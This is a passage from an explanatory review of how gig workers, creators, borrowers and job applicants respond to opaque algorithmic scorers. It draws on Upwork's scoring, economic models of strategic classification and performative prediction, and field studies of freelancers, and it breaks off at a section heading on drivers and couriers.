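# How People Change Their Behaviour Around Opaque Algorithmic Scorers, and What It Predicts

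## What opaque scorers are and how people respond to them

An opaque scorer is a system that ranks, rates or selects people by a rule they cannot see, understand or rely on to stay the same. Freelance marketplaces use such systems to order the workers a client sees, and social media platforms use them to choose which posts reach an audience. Lenders use them to price or refuse loans, and employers use them to sort applications. The people being scored still have to decide which jobs to accept, what to post or whether to apply. Sociologists, economists and computer scientists have studied those decisions, usually for one group at a time.

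Upwork, a marketplace where clients hire freelancers, gives each freelancer a Job Success Score, a percentage meant to reflect client satisfaction. Upwork calls 90% or above excellent and warns that a freelancer below 79% may struggle to win new projects. Suppose a translator's score falls from 93% to 86% overnight, with no new review visible. A client may have left a poor review that the translator cannot read yet. According to Upwork's *Leave Feedback on a Contract*, a review stays hidden until both sides have written one or 14 days have passed, but it can affect the score before then. An old contract may have dropped out of the calculation, which ignores contracts whose last payment is more than 24 months old. A large contract may have pushed out smaller ones. Even without a complaint, the score can fall when a run of good jobs passes the six-month mark, because Upwork calculates it daily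 over 6, 12 and 24 months and displays the best of the three.

The translator has some help from an "insights" page that marks whether each contract raised or lowered the score. Upwork also publishes several of the factors and a few of their weights. Jobs with higher earnings count for more, and every 90 days of continued payment from a client counts as an extra job, up to eight. But the page does not show past scores, and the published factors do not add up to a formula, so the translator can list possible causes of a change in the score but cannot tell which one was responsible. This matters because, according to Upwork's *How we use client feedback to maintain marketplace quality*, the company stops freelancers from taking new contracts once several clients have expressed dissatisfaction.

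### Why a rule can be opaque

A scorer can be opaque because its owner keeps the rule secret, because the rule is too complex to follow, or because the rule keeps changing. *How the machine thinks*, an article on systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, covers the first two reasons. It separates deliberate corporate or state secrecy from the public's lack of technical training and from the opacity caused by machine-learning methods and the scale at which they run. Lack of training and the nature of the method have much the same effect on the people being scored, who could not follow the rule even if they were given it. The third reason comes from *The Invisible Cage* (Rahman, 2021), a field study of freelancers on a labour platform, which describes a form of control in which people can predict neither the criteria for success nor changes to them.

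Secrecy, complexity and change have different remedies. Publishing a rule ends secrecy, but it does little for someone who cannot follow the rule, and it helps with a changing rule only while the published version is current. Upwork has all three problems in a mild form. It does not publish its formula, the overlapping time windows are hard to reason about, and the inputs have changed. Clients used to give a private rating that counted towards the score, but the company dropped it because it "felt unclear and confusing", according to Upwork's *How to view and share your feedback from clients*.

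An algorithm that is complex for a computer is not always complex for a person. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Without any information about the algorithm, participants predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. They did best when the algorithm tracked a concept that comes readily to mind, that is coherent, and that people and the algorithm apply in the same way. Some algorithms that met these conditions ran on large language models. When any condition failed, people did little better than chance, even if the algorithm only counted certain terms. So people may find a scorer built on a very large model easier to anticipate than a short formula with unusual inputs.

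### Gig workers, creators, borrowers and job applicants

Four groups recur in the research, and their situations differ in ways that affect how much they can learn.

| Group | What the scorer rates | What people learn about the rule | How fast feedback comes | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gig workers | Client ratings, completed jobs, availability, price | Often the main factors and their own score, seldom the formula | Daily, though its cause may be hidden | Access to work, sometimes the account itself |
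| Content creators | Likes, shares, comments, views, viewing time | General guidance, seldom the exact ranking rule | Usually hours or days, through view counts | Audience and, for professionals, income |
| Borrowers | Repayment record, debts, length of credit history | Broad factors and, in the United States, the main reasons for a refusal | Usually weeks or months | Credit and its price, housing |
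| Job applicants | CVs, test answers, recorded interviews | Often nothing beyond the outcome | Days or weeks, or never | A job |

Gig workers are the best-documented group. Eurofound's *Online platform work in the European Union*, a 2026 survey of 3,830 people in 15 EU countries who do platform work entirely online, placed 43% of them under "comprehensive control", a mix of intensive surveillance, game-like incentives and limited autonomy. Another 29% worked under competitive rankings with moderate surveillance. Eurofound used a convenience sample, so these shares can't be generalised to all platform workers. Roughly half of the respondents treated platform work as their main or only occupation, so a fall in the rankings lowers their wages.

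Creators receive many numbers but little explanation. According to Popowski and colleagues, most large platforms rank posts by some combination of the signals in the table and favour newer posts, but tend not to explain exactly how their algorithms behave. Borrowers in the United States get more explanation than most creators, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a person whom a lender refuses to the specific reasons. But borrowers can't learn quickly by experimenting, because a missed payment stays on the record for years and few people can risk experimenting with their own debts.

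The chance to try repeatedly may matter more than any of this. A courier or video maker can try something one day and see the result the next. A job applicant makes one attempt with each employer, gets a rejection or silence, and never learns how a different CV would have done. Applicants must therefore get their ideas about the scorer mostly from advice, rumour and the press, while gig workers and creators can check rumours against their own experience.

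### Beliefs and the behaviour that follows

A folk theory is a person's informal account of how a scorer works, put together from experience, talk and guesswork. The term comes from psychology, and *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) describes folk theories as intuitive explanations that help people predict and make sense of a system. A folk theory is looser than what designers call a mental model, an internal picture of a system that lets a user predict what a different button would do, and it can include a view of the owner's motives. For example, delivery workers in India often complain that newcomers to a platform get more orders and better pay than experienced workers, according to an interviewee in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026). They may be right, for instance because a platform wants to keep new recruits, or they may be remembering their own good first weeks.

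Anticipatory conformity means changing one's behaviour in advance to fit what one expects a scorer to reward, without being told to. A courier conforms in this sense by taking a badly paid order at midnight because they think refusals push them down the queue. The term comes from Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School, who discussed it in her 1988 book on computerised workplaces, *In the Age of the Smart Machine*. The book's central metaphor is the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching. *Big other* (Zuboff, 2015) defines the term more narrowly, as choosing to conform in order to evade sanctions and blend in. The wider definition suits scorers better because they hand out work and visibility as well as penalties. Either definition should keep Zuboff's point that conformity implies at least a possible difference between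 what a person would have done and what they chose to do, which means that observing only their choice is not enough to identify conformity.

A chilling effect occurs when a person refrains from lawful, legitimate behaviour for fear of how someone may later record or judge it. For example, someone worried about debt might not search online for bankruptcy advice in case a lender finds out. Büchi, Festic and Latzer (2022), in *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance*, link the effect to dataveillance, the automated, continuous collection and analysis of people's digital traces.

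The remaining two terms, gaming and improvement, apply to people who do act on the score. Gaming changes what the scorer measures without changing the quality it is meant to detect, while improvement changes the quality itself, so that the person deserves the better score. *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (Marxist Sociology, 2021) describes online sellers who pay customers for good reviews and video makers who pay outside firms to inflate their view counts. Both groups are gaming. A translator who studies legal vocabulary and then makes fewer mistakes in contracts is improving.

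In practice, it can be hard to tell gaming from improvement. *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025), an ethnography, describes freelancers in Bangladesh copying the wording of high-performing service descriptions. This is gaming if the wording only attracts clicks, but it is closer to improvement if it teaches a beginner what clients need to know before they order. The same copied paragraph could do both. Upwork's credit for long relationships raises a similar difficulty. A freelancer can earn it by keeping a client for four months through good work, but by the published description, a freelancer who persuades a client to hold back a small final payment until the ninety-first day would earn it too.

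In all these responses, a belief about the rule leads people to expect a reward or penalty, and that expectation changes their behaviour. Büchi and colleagues propose a theoretical model of this process for the chilling effect. In their model, a stronger sense of being under dataveillance makes people think bad outcomes are more likely and makes them less favourable towards communicating online, and both lower their intention to do it. Each step could fail. A person may believe that a platform punishes days off and not care, or may care but have no other choice. The belief can be vague and need not even concern the rule. In the AI assessment effect, people present themselves as more analytical simply because they learn that an AI, rather than a human, will judge them.

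Zuboff (2015) objects to the chain itself. She argues that when observation reaches into every part of life, people stop consciously anticipating and simply respond to stimuli, "not as action but as result". If so, interviews and surveys would miss much of the influence on people, because they can detect only what people notice, and researchers would need records of what people did to detect the rest. Her argument rests mainly on a close reading of two articles by Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, not on measurements of behaviour, so it is better taken as a warning about method than as a finding.

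### Four levels of disclosure

Transparency laws and campaigns act on people's beliefs about a scorer, the first step in the chain. "Transparency" can mean any of four levels of disclosure. At the lowest level, people learn only that a scorer is in use. At the second, they learn which factors count, and at the third, they learn the full rule. At the fourth, they learn their own score and the reasons for it.

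Privacy International's *Time to deliver answers*, an open letter from 12 organisations, asked the food delivery companies Just Eat Takeaway, Uber and Deliveroo for a public register of the algorithms that manage workers, which would tell people that a scorer exists. It also asked for the most important reasons behind each algorithmic decision. The EU's Platform to Business Regulation obliges platforms to explain their main ranking parameters but lets them withhold details that would help people game the system (Wang, 2026, *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*). Scorers with fully public rules are rare, but simple examples include a feed in reverse chronological order and Reddit's original ranking by upvotes minus downvotes.

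The fourth level does not require the third. A borrower can learn that a high balance led to a rejection without knowing how the lender weighs balances in general. More disclosure is also not always more useful to the person who receives it. People who are told only that a scorer is in use know to be careful but not about what, so they are likely to conform or hold back based on guesses. A list of factors shows them what matters but not how much. The full rule shows which efforts will raise a score most, both to people who want to earn the signal and to people who want to fake it.

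### Why the evidence is hard to read

Researchers usually know no more about the scoring rule than the people they study. They can ask freelancers what they believe and perhaps watch how they respond, but cannot tell whether the beliefs are true or the responses sensible. Popowski and colleagues observe that most studies of folk theories examine what the theories reveal about people's perceptions and do not try to identify misperceptions.

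Workers can't settle the question from outcomes either. Wang gives the example of a freelancer with an empty calendar. Clients' tastes may have shifted, demand may have fallen, the freelancer may have edited their profile, or the platform may have intervened. These causes look the same to the freelancer, and telling them apart would require knowing what work was available at the time, how the algorithm chose among workers and whether this worker's eligibility had changed. The same ambiguity makes false theories hard to disprove. A freelancer who rewrites their profile during a slack month and then sees bookings return has good reason to credit the rewrite, even if demand would have recovered anyway.

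Official documents can sometimes show whether a freelancer's theory of a score is right, but Upwork's conflict on two points. One page assures freelancers that a lack of long-term client relationships "does not count against you", while *What factors affect my Job Success Score* lists "lack of long-term contracts" among the negative influences. The insights page still explains a warning mark by saying that private feedback may differ from public feedback, although Upwork says elsewhere that private feedback no longer counts. A researcher therefore could not use these documents to judge a freelancer's theory on either point. Freelancers who suspected that friendly clients were secretly marking them down were right under the old rule, because private feedback did count then.

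Researchers who build the scorer themselves, as Popowski and colleagues did with their 25 ranking algorithms, know the rule and can mark every prediction right or wrong. This setup is less realistic, because the participants were guessing the order of strangers' posts, with no income at stake and without months to learn. In fieldwork, people do have income at stake and months to learn, but the researchers don't know the rule.

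## What economic models predict when the scoring rule is hidden

Economists and computer scientists can avoid the problem of not knowing the rule by writing it themselves. Their models specify the scorer's formula and the costs people face, and assume that everyone does whatever leaves them best off. The modellers can then work out what someone with a given belief about the rule would do, and how much worse off that person would be if the belief were false. The results describe idealised people and depend heavily on the assumptions, so two careful models can disagree about whether secrecy benefits anyone.

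### A game in which the scorer moves first

Most of this work belongs to strategic classification, the study of scoring rules whose subjects change their behaviour in response. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the basic game. The scorer commits to a rule that accepts some people and rejects the rest. People see the rule and can then change their features (whatever the scorer measures) at a cost. The scorer applies the rule to the changed features without seeing the original ones. Acceptance is worth 1 to a person and rejection −1, so someone facing rejection will change their features to gain acceptance if that costs less than 2. The scorer wants its decisions to match what people deserved on their original features, and it can anticipate their changes because it knows what each would cost.

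Their example is a school that counts the books in applicants' homes when it admits pupils, because it has noticed that pupils from homes with many books do well. Books are cheap, and parents can buy ones that nobody reads. This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) credits the familiar wording to Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

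As an invented example, suppose the school wants pupils whose homes had more than 100 books before anyone heard of the rule, and the cost of books means no family will buy more than 49 to get in. If the school requires 101 books, every family that started with at least 52 will qualify. If it requires 150, only families that started with at least 101 will qualify, so the school admits exactly the pupils it wanted. But families that started with 101 to 149 books have to buy more, even though the school already wanted their children.

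This works only if the school knows what books cost each family and each family knows the bar. Hardt and colleagues proved that a scorer can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure like this one. For costs in general, even finding a rule close to the best one is computationally intractable.

### What a wrong guess costs

People can raise many scores a little at a time. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) model this case in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* and test their method on phone users in Kenya. The score is a weighted sum of behaviours, with weights b. Changing behaviour by an amount d costs ½dᵀCd, where the matrix C records how hard each behaviour is to change. Doubling a change therefore quadruples its cost. A person who knows the rule picks d to maximise b·d − ½dᵀCd. Setting the derivative to zero gives b = Cd, so the best change is d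 = C⁻¹b. The model thus predicts that people shift most on behaviours that carry a large weight and are easy to change.

Suppose a freelance marketplace scores two behaviours. Quick replies to clients have a weight of 3, and the number of bids a freelancer sends has a weight of −1, because the platform treats mass bidding as spam. The effort of changing behaviour is half the sum of the squared changes, so a freelancer does best by changing each behaviour by its weight. A freelancer who knows the rule therefore raises quick replies by 3 units and cuts bids by 1. This raises the score by 3×3 + (−1)×(−1) = 10 and takes ½(9 + 1) = 5 units of effort, for a net gain of 5.

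Another freelancer has read on a forum that the weights are 1 for replies and 2 for bids. They raise replies by 1 and bids by 2, expecting to gain 5 at a cost of 2.5. The real gain is 3×1 + (−1)×2 = 1, so they end up 1.5 worse off than if they had done nothing. But because their score went up, they may well think the forum was right.

| What the freelancer believes | Change in replies and bids | Gain in score | Cost | Net |
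|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct weights (3, −1) | +3, −1 | 10 | 5 | +5 |
| The right directions at half the size (1.5, −0.5) | +1.5, −0.5 | 5 | 1.25 | +3.75 |
| Nothing counts (0, 0) | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The forum's theory (1, 2) | +1, +2 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

With these costs, acting on a belief beats doing nothing only if the believed weights are closer to the true weights than all-zero weights would be. Acting cautiously on the right theory captures most of the benefit, while acting confidently on a theory that gets one direction wrong can be worse than doing nothing. A published list of the factors and their directions would have spared the forum reader the extra bids, even without the exact weights.

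Uncertainty about the weights does little on its own to change behaviour in this model. Because the score is a simple sum, people do best by acting on their average guess for each weight. Someone who thinks bids are equally likely to have a weight of +2 or −2 has no reason to change how they bid.

Björkegren and colleagues also point out that gaming does not always make a score less accurate. If everyone can game equally well, all scores shift by the same amount and the ranking stays the same, even though everyone has spent effort on gaming. The ranking becomes less accurate when some people can game more easily than others, for instance because they are better with technology or have more free time.

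### When it pays to hold back

Penalties affect people differently from weights. Suppose an act, such as taking a day off as a courier or searching for bankruptcy advice, is worth 4 to someone who fears that a scorer may punish it with a hidden penalty of 50. If they believe the chance of the penalty is p, the act is worth 4 − 50p to them, which is negative when p exceeds 8%. If they believe the chance is 10%, they drop the act. If the real chance is 1%, they have given up something worth 3.5 on average.

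People may hold back even if the penalty does not exist, and those who do never find out whether it exists because, unlike the freelancer, they get no new score. The scorer's records do not show the lost benefit either, because there is no act to record. The larger the feared penalty, the less likely it has to seem to deter someone. If a person fears losing an account worth 400 to them, a 1% chance of losing it is enough to cancel out the value of an act worth 4.

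None of this requires knowledge of the rule, so it can happen even at the lowest level of disclosure. A credible promise that a particular act does not count would remove the fear, even if the scorer disclosed nothing else.

### How secrecy can hurt the scorer

The usual argument for secrecy is that people can't game a rule they can't see, and there is some support for it. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of Colombia, where local officials learned the eligibility formula for a welfare programme. The manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. But Hardt and colleagues warned that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions.

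*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) models people who don't know the scoring rule. They estimate it from a sample of other people's features and the decisions those people received, then respond to their estimate. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the scorer's error rate when people respond to their estimate, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule.

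The school example shows why this price can be high. Suppose the school keeps its bar of 150 books secret and families guess that it is 145. Every family that started with 101 to 144 books buys enough to reach 145, and the school rejects them all. Families with 145 to 149 buy nothing because they think they are safe, and they are rejected too. A guess that is five books too low therefore shuts out every family that needed to buy books to get in. If families instead guess 155, only those that started with 101 to 105 give up, and the rest get in after overspending.

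Ghalme and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. Anyone whose result changes when the rule is kept secret goes from being accepted to being rejected. The price of opacity must be positive if these people's share of the population is more than twice the scorer's error rate under a public rule.

They then simulated the effect with 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. When each borrower could learn from only a few decisions, secrecy raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points, and the lender rejected roughly half of the qualified borrowers it would have accepted under a public rule. With 4,096 decisions to learn from, secrecy still raised the error rate by about 4 points. One simulated borrower would have got her loan with her real details, but the lender had refused almost all of her contacts on the site. She inferred the wrong rule from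 their refusals, changed her details and was refused too. The loan records are real, but the borrowers' responses are simulated, and "qualified" means that the site's own risk score was good, not that the person repaid.

Ghalme and colleagues' result assumes that the scorer raises its bar to allow for gaming, as the school did, and expects people to know where the bar is. If the scorer knew what people wrongly believed, it could adjust the rule and avoid the loss. The price of opacity can even be negative, because people's mistakes sometimes cancel out the scorer's own. Where the assumptions hold, the harm should be greatest for people who see few decisions, which describes job applicants better than gig workers.

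### When disclosure helps the firm and not the applicants

In Ghalme and colleagues' model, the changes people make never improve them. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a hiring firm that uses one feature that improves people, such as education, and one that only tends to go with skill. Carnegie Mellon University's *Firm Managers May Benefit from Transparency in Machine-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a summary of the later version in the journal *Management Science*, gives wearing glasses as an example of the second kind. Education is easier for skilled applicants to get than for unskilled ones. Glasses cost almost nothing, but applicants don't know that they count while the rule is secret.

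The following numbers meet the model's conditions. Half of the applicants are skilled. A skilled worker produces 16, an unskilled worker produces nothing, education adds 5 to either one's output, and the job pays 10. Education costs a skilled applicant 4 and an unskilled one 12. Glasses are worn by 80% of skilled applicants and 20% of unskilled ones.

While the rule is secret, the firm hires everyone who wears glasses. Education would raise a skilled applicant's chance of a job from 80% to at most 100%. That gain is worth 2, but education costs 4, so nobody gets it. On average, a skilled applicant gets 8, an unskilled one gets 2, and the firm makes 1.4 per applicant. If the firm publishes the rule, everyone puts on glasses, so the firm can no longer use them to identify skilled applicants. Skilled applicants now need education to stand out, so they pay 4 for a job worth 10, and their payoff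 falls to 6. Unskilled applicants get nothing, and the firm's profit rises to 5.5 per applicant.

The effect of publishing the rule depends on the cost of education. If education costs everyone more than the wage, publishing removes the firm's only evidence of skill, so it hires nobody and both sides lose. If education is so cheap that everyone already has it, publishing leads the firm to hire everybody, which helps applicants and hurts the firm. Between these extremes, Wang and colleagues found cases in which both sides gain. They also found that the better the proxy predicts skill, the wider the range of education costs at which the firm may gain by publishing, because a good proxy lets skilled applicants be hired without education.

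These predictions depend on applicants being unable to guess the proxy while the rule is secret. If a rumour spread that the firm favoured glasses, applicants would wear them, and the firm would lose the benefit of secrecy without publishing the rule. The model also assumes that education makes workers more productive. If education only signalled skill, disclosure would lead skilled applicants to spend money on something that helped nobody. The model leaves out privacy and competition, and Carnegie Mellon University gives both as reasons a firm might still keep its rule secret.

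The two models differ on whether disclosure helps qualified people because they differ on what those people must do to pass when the rule is hidden. In the lending model, the threshold is high, and qualified borrowers must act to meet it without knowing where it is. In the hiring model, most skilled applicants pass without doing anything, and disclosure removes that advantage. Anyone applying either result to a real scorer would therefore want to know whether qualified people currently have to make an effort to pass.

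### When the scorer keeps retraining

Real scorers change their rules as new data come in, so people may be responding to an old version. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who can't see the current rule and act on what they have observed of past ones.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of such loops. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case, in which the data change because people adjust their features.

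In this theory, a model is stable if it is the best model for the data it gives rise to, so that retraining returns the same model. It is optimal if no other model would do better once people had responded to that other model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if ε < γ/β. ε measures how far the data shift for each unit of change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss (the function that measures prediction error) curves around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

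In a simulation based on 18,357 credit records, borrowers adjusted three features, including their number of open credit lines, using the same best-response formula as the freelancer. The scoring rule settled within a few rounds of retraining when features were hard to change, but did not settle when they were easy to change. This implies that platforms whose signals are easy to fake are the most likely to keep changing their rules.

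Retraining can also take a very long time to work. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a scorer that put most of its weight on the behaviour that was easiest to fake. They chose this case to show how standard methods can fail, so the errors are not typical. The scorer's average squared error was 0.27 while people behaved naturally and 3,961 once they responded to the rule. Retraining on all past data cut the error to 626, then 8.4, then 4.4. A rule designed with gaming in mind had an error of 1.94 from the start, and retraining took about a thousand rounds to get close to that. Retraining on only the latest data never settled, and the weight on the easily faked behaviour swung between high and low, so good advice on how to raise a score would have become bad advice after a later round.

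Stability doesn't guarantee quality. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst possible model. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a newer result in which a scorer comes close to stability no matter how strongly people react, provided it updates with a suitable learning method and then picks at random among its past models. But such a system would be unpredictable by design for the people it scores. Björkegren and colleagues object to randomised rules because people could no longer know how the scorer evaluates them.

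*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) replaces the single scorer with a population of lenders, some moderate and some strict. Reliable borrowers can apply as they are or pay to strengthen their application. Unreliable borrowers can cheaply fake a better application or pay more to become reliable. Over time, lenders and borrowers move towards whichever strategies earn more than average. When half of the borrowers were reliable and moderate lenders could not detect faking, every starting point the researchers tried ended with strict lenders. This matches the school's bar of 150 books, though nobody planned it. The strict lenders made no mistakes, but every reliable borrower had to pay extra to get a loan and unreliable borrowers had no reason to improve.

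When moderate lenders could detect faking, 96% of starting points led to an outcome in which lenders were moderate, reliable borrowers bore no extra burden and the others really improved. Couto and colleagues also modelled recourse, in which strict lenders tell rejected applicants what to change. Recourse usually led unreliable borrowers to improve, but reliable ones generally still bore an extra burden. From some starting points it produced cycles in which lenders relaxed, faking spread, lenders tightened and borrowers improved again. The recourse model assumes that strict lenders still catch anyone who uses the advice to cheat.

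Faster retraining did not protect the lenders. When 85% of borrowers were reliable, having lenders adapt five times as fast raised the share of starting points that ended in unchecked faking from 30% to 52%. In an earlier model by Zrnic and colleagues, faster updates reduced the risk for both sides. Couto and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from having many lenders, but this is still an open question.

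### Beliefs, fear and talk

People in these models can be mistaken about the rule, but usually only because they have seen too few decisions. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) has people start with beliefs about a partly hidden rule and revise them after each round of decisions. Because it relies on repeated decisions, this approach suits couriers and video makers better than job applicants. It does not suit people who have not considered the real rule as a possibility. People also respond to rules that they only suspect. Björkegren and colleagues cite an experiment in which a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, and people then under-reported owning them by 16% in a follow-up survey to look poorer.

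Most models also treat people as fully rational. *Beyond Rational Illusion* adds loss aversion, distorted probabilities and a tendency to judge results against a reference point. These could make people hold back at risks that a standard model would treat as negligible. If a loss weighs twice as much as a gain, the feared penalty of 50 counts as 100, and the person drops the act worth 4 once they think the chance of the penalty is above 4%, rather than 8%. If they also treat a 2% chance as though it were 5%, they will drop it at 2%.

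The third gap is that the models leave out conversation. Ghalme and colleagues let borrowers see the results of people near them in a network, and Couto and colleagues let successful strategies spread. But people also pass on explanations, which can spread whether or not they are true. Björkegren and colleagues found more than 50,000 websites containing the phrase "hack your credit score". Some of this talk could make people better informed, as when volunteers in Germany pooled their data to reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. It could also give thousands of people the same wrong guess, so that their mistakes no longer cancel out.

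Some groups also have better information than others. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes a model in which people learn a hidden rule only from others like themselves, which makes the scorer's decisions unfair between groups. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) adds that people may not know which of their features cause the quality the scorer is looking for. A freelancer who sincerely wants to improve could then work on the wrong thing, and the scorer might reward it.

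## Interviews and fieldwork with gig workers

Economic models don't explain where most beliefs about a scorer come from. Sociologists and management researchers have studied this, and what people do when they can't settle on a belief, by interviewing gig workers, reading their forums and signing up for the work themselves.

### A platform that hid its rating rule

Rahman, who coined the phrase "invisible cage", spent more than three years studying a large freelancing platform. He registered as a user, interviewed freelancers and clients, and collected company messages and forum discussions. He gives the platform a pseudonym, but Bellesia, Mattarelli and Bertolotti (2022), in *Algorithms and their Affordances*, refer to the people he studied as Upwork workers.

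Gaskell's *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work* describes a platform where freelancers could once understand how their ratings worked. Clients scored each project, and more valuable projects counted for more. But the rating was easy to game, and nearly everyone had close to five stars, so the platform's software struggled to tell freelancers apart. In the models, gaming leaves a ranking intact if everyone can game equally well. But a five-star scale has a maximum, so the ranking disappears once nearly everyone reaches it.

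The platform therefore brought in a score with a hidden formula, and fewer freelancers received the highest marks. According to Rahman's summary for the Marxist Sociology Blog, when a project ended, some freelancers' scores rose, some stayed the same, and others fell although the freelancers could not detect anything wrong with the project. Even the highest-rated freelancers could not work out why. One compared the score to a school grade "based on criteria you didn't know about". People who thought they had worked out the formula could not confirm it, because either the algorithm had changed or other freelancers had seen it behave differently. In *Invisible cages*, the dissertation that preceded the article, Rahman (2019) called the result "superstitious reactivity", in which people could never verify whether their actions had helped.

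Knowing the scoring formula would not have removed all of the freelancers' uncertainty. Rahman's book *Inside the Invisible Cage* (2024) quotes terms of service that let the platform delete any feedback that, in its sole judgement, conflicted with its business interests. None of the people he interviewed said they had read these terms. Freelancers also could not appeal against a score.

When the platform replaced its readable rule with an opaque one, the new score also gave fewer people top marks. A freelancer who loses a top mark has reason to worry however clear the rule is, so interviews after the switch can't separate that worry from the effect of secrecy.

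### Experimenting or holding back

Rahman found that freelancers broadly responded to the new score either by experimenting with ways to raise it or by limiting their activity on the platform. Their response depended on how much they relied on the platform for work, whether their score had dropped, and how successful they generally were there.

According to Gaskell, highly rated freelancers who earned much of their income on the platform tended to experiment if their score had recently dropped, and held back to protect it if it hadn't. This caution makes sense because any untested change could raise or lower an opaque score, and someone already near the top has much more to lose than to gain.

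In Rahman's own summary, by contrast, dependent freelancers whose scores had dropped tried to persuade clients to deal with them off the platform, at the risk of having their accounts suspended. Gaskell counts this as a form of holding back. The same freelancer could experiment with new clients while moving a trusted one off the platform. In both accounts, dependence and setbacks shaped the response, but the accounts don't support a firm rule for predicting what a given freelancer will do.

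Freelancers who did not depend on the platform looked for work elsewhere, although no other platform offered the same access to clients. The platform earned nothing on work done elsewhere. It may also have lost information, because loyal clients who left with a freelancer would no longer write good reviews there.

Only some of the ways gig workers constrain their activity are chilling effects. Turning down an unfamiliar client for fear of a bad rating is one, but moving a client off the platform is closer to evasion.

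### Pacifying the algorithm

Bucher, Schou and Waldkirch (2020), in *Pacifying the Algorithm*, analysed 12,294 comments that freelancers had posted in an online community without a researcher prompting them. The commenters described what the paper calls "anticipatory compliance practices", much like anticipatory conformity. They undervalued their own work, contacted fewer clients, kept their emotions in check and tried to avoid attention. Bellesia and colleagues, describing the same findings, add that some freelancers avoided language that might get them suspended and gave clients free extras to win good ratings.

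These freelancers were complying with mechanisms they assumed existed. Bucher and colleagues argue that workers help create the algorithm's power in this way. For example, if freelancers send fewer messages because they believe a platform punishes people who contact too many clients, the platform gets less spam whether or not the penalty exists, and it never has to state a limit. The freelancers may end up following a stricter limit than the platform would have set.

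The thousands of comments are not independent observations, because forum members read one another's posts and one theory can appear in hundreds of them. People whose accounts run smoothly may also have less reason to post. The comments are good evidence that these practices exist and of how freelancers justify them, but they can't show how common the practices are.

Some of the practices also have ordinary explanations. Newcomers to many trades charge less, whether or not an algorithm is judging them. Interviews can help here because researchers can ask people their reasons. Bellesia and colleagues interviewed 66 freelancers between 2017 and 2019 on a platform they call GigStars, which displays a percentage score only after a freelancer has completed six reviewed jobs. Many had cut their prices to get through this initial period. A translator described "more or less giving away work for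 free" to collect five-star reviews. Several software developers took translation or database work because small, easy jobs brought in reviews faster. Taking these jobs counts as conformity by Zuboff's test, since the developers went back to the work they wanted once they had reviews.

After that, their approaches diverged. Some treated the score as an advertisement and reminded clients to leave feedback, took on small jobs after their score dropped, and avoided clients with poor records. Others saw the score as part of who they were. They chose clients carefully and built long relationships, but reported more anxiety and stress. A few treated it as a rule of the game and concentrated on the work. Bellesia and colleagues conclude that the same score can feel bearable or even exciting to one freelancer and oppressive to another. Their study also adds career stage to Rahman's two factors, because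 nearly everyone conformed at the start.

Some of the freelancers' beliefs can be checked against what GigStars told them. The platform warned that several long-open contracts or several jobs without feedback would lower a score. Harry, a designer, blamed an idle contract for a fall from 96 to 94 and closed it, which fits the guidance. Another designer, Adam, asked dissatisfied clients to leave no feedback, because he had noticed that unrated jobs did not count towards his score. That seems to conflict with the guidance, but one unrated job might be harmless while several would hurt, so his tactic might work only if he used it rarely. The platform did not publish enough for him to know how many unrated jobs would lower his score.

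Most of the sample were successful freelancers. Of the 66, 31 had a score of 100% and another 19 were above 90%. Freelancers who used the same tactics and failed would mostly have left the platform before anyone could interview them. A freelancer's account of underbilling for months and then prospering may therefore be true without showing that underbilling works.

Surveys can better show how common the fear is. Wood and Lehdonvirta (2022), in *Platforms disrupting reputation*, surveyed 436 remote gig workers in the UK and 430 elsewhere in Europe. According to the University of Bristol's announcement, 67% of the UK group and 62% of the others agreed that "reputational insecurity" was widespread. The announcement also describes the result as seven in ten workers worrying that unfair feedback would harm their earnings, which is a different claim, since a person can think a fear is widespread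 without sharing it. The survey also lacks a comparison with freelancers who find work by word of mouth, who may worry about their reputations just as much.

Wood and Lehdonvirta also interviewed workers in cities including London, New York and Manila. Some made free revisions to keep clients happy. Others cancelled the contract and handed over the finished work for free if they thought the client might leave a bad rating. These workers gave up a sure payment to avoid an uncertain penalty, as in the model of the feared penalty, though here the penalty could really happen.

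### Drivers and couriers

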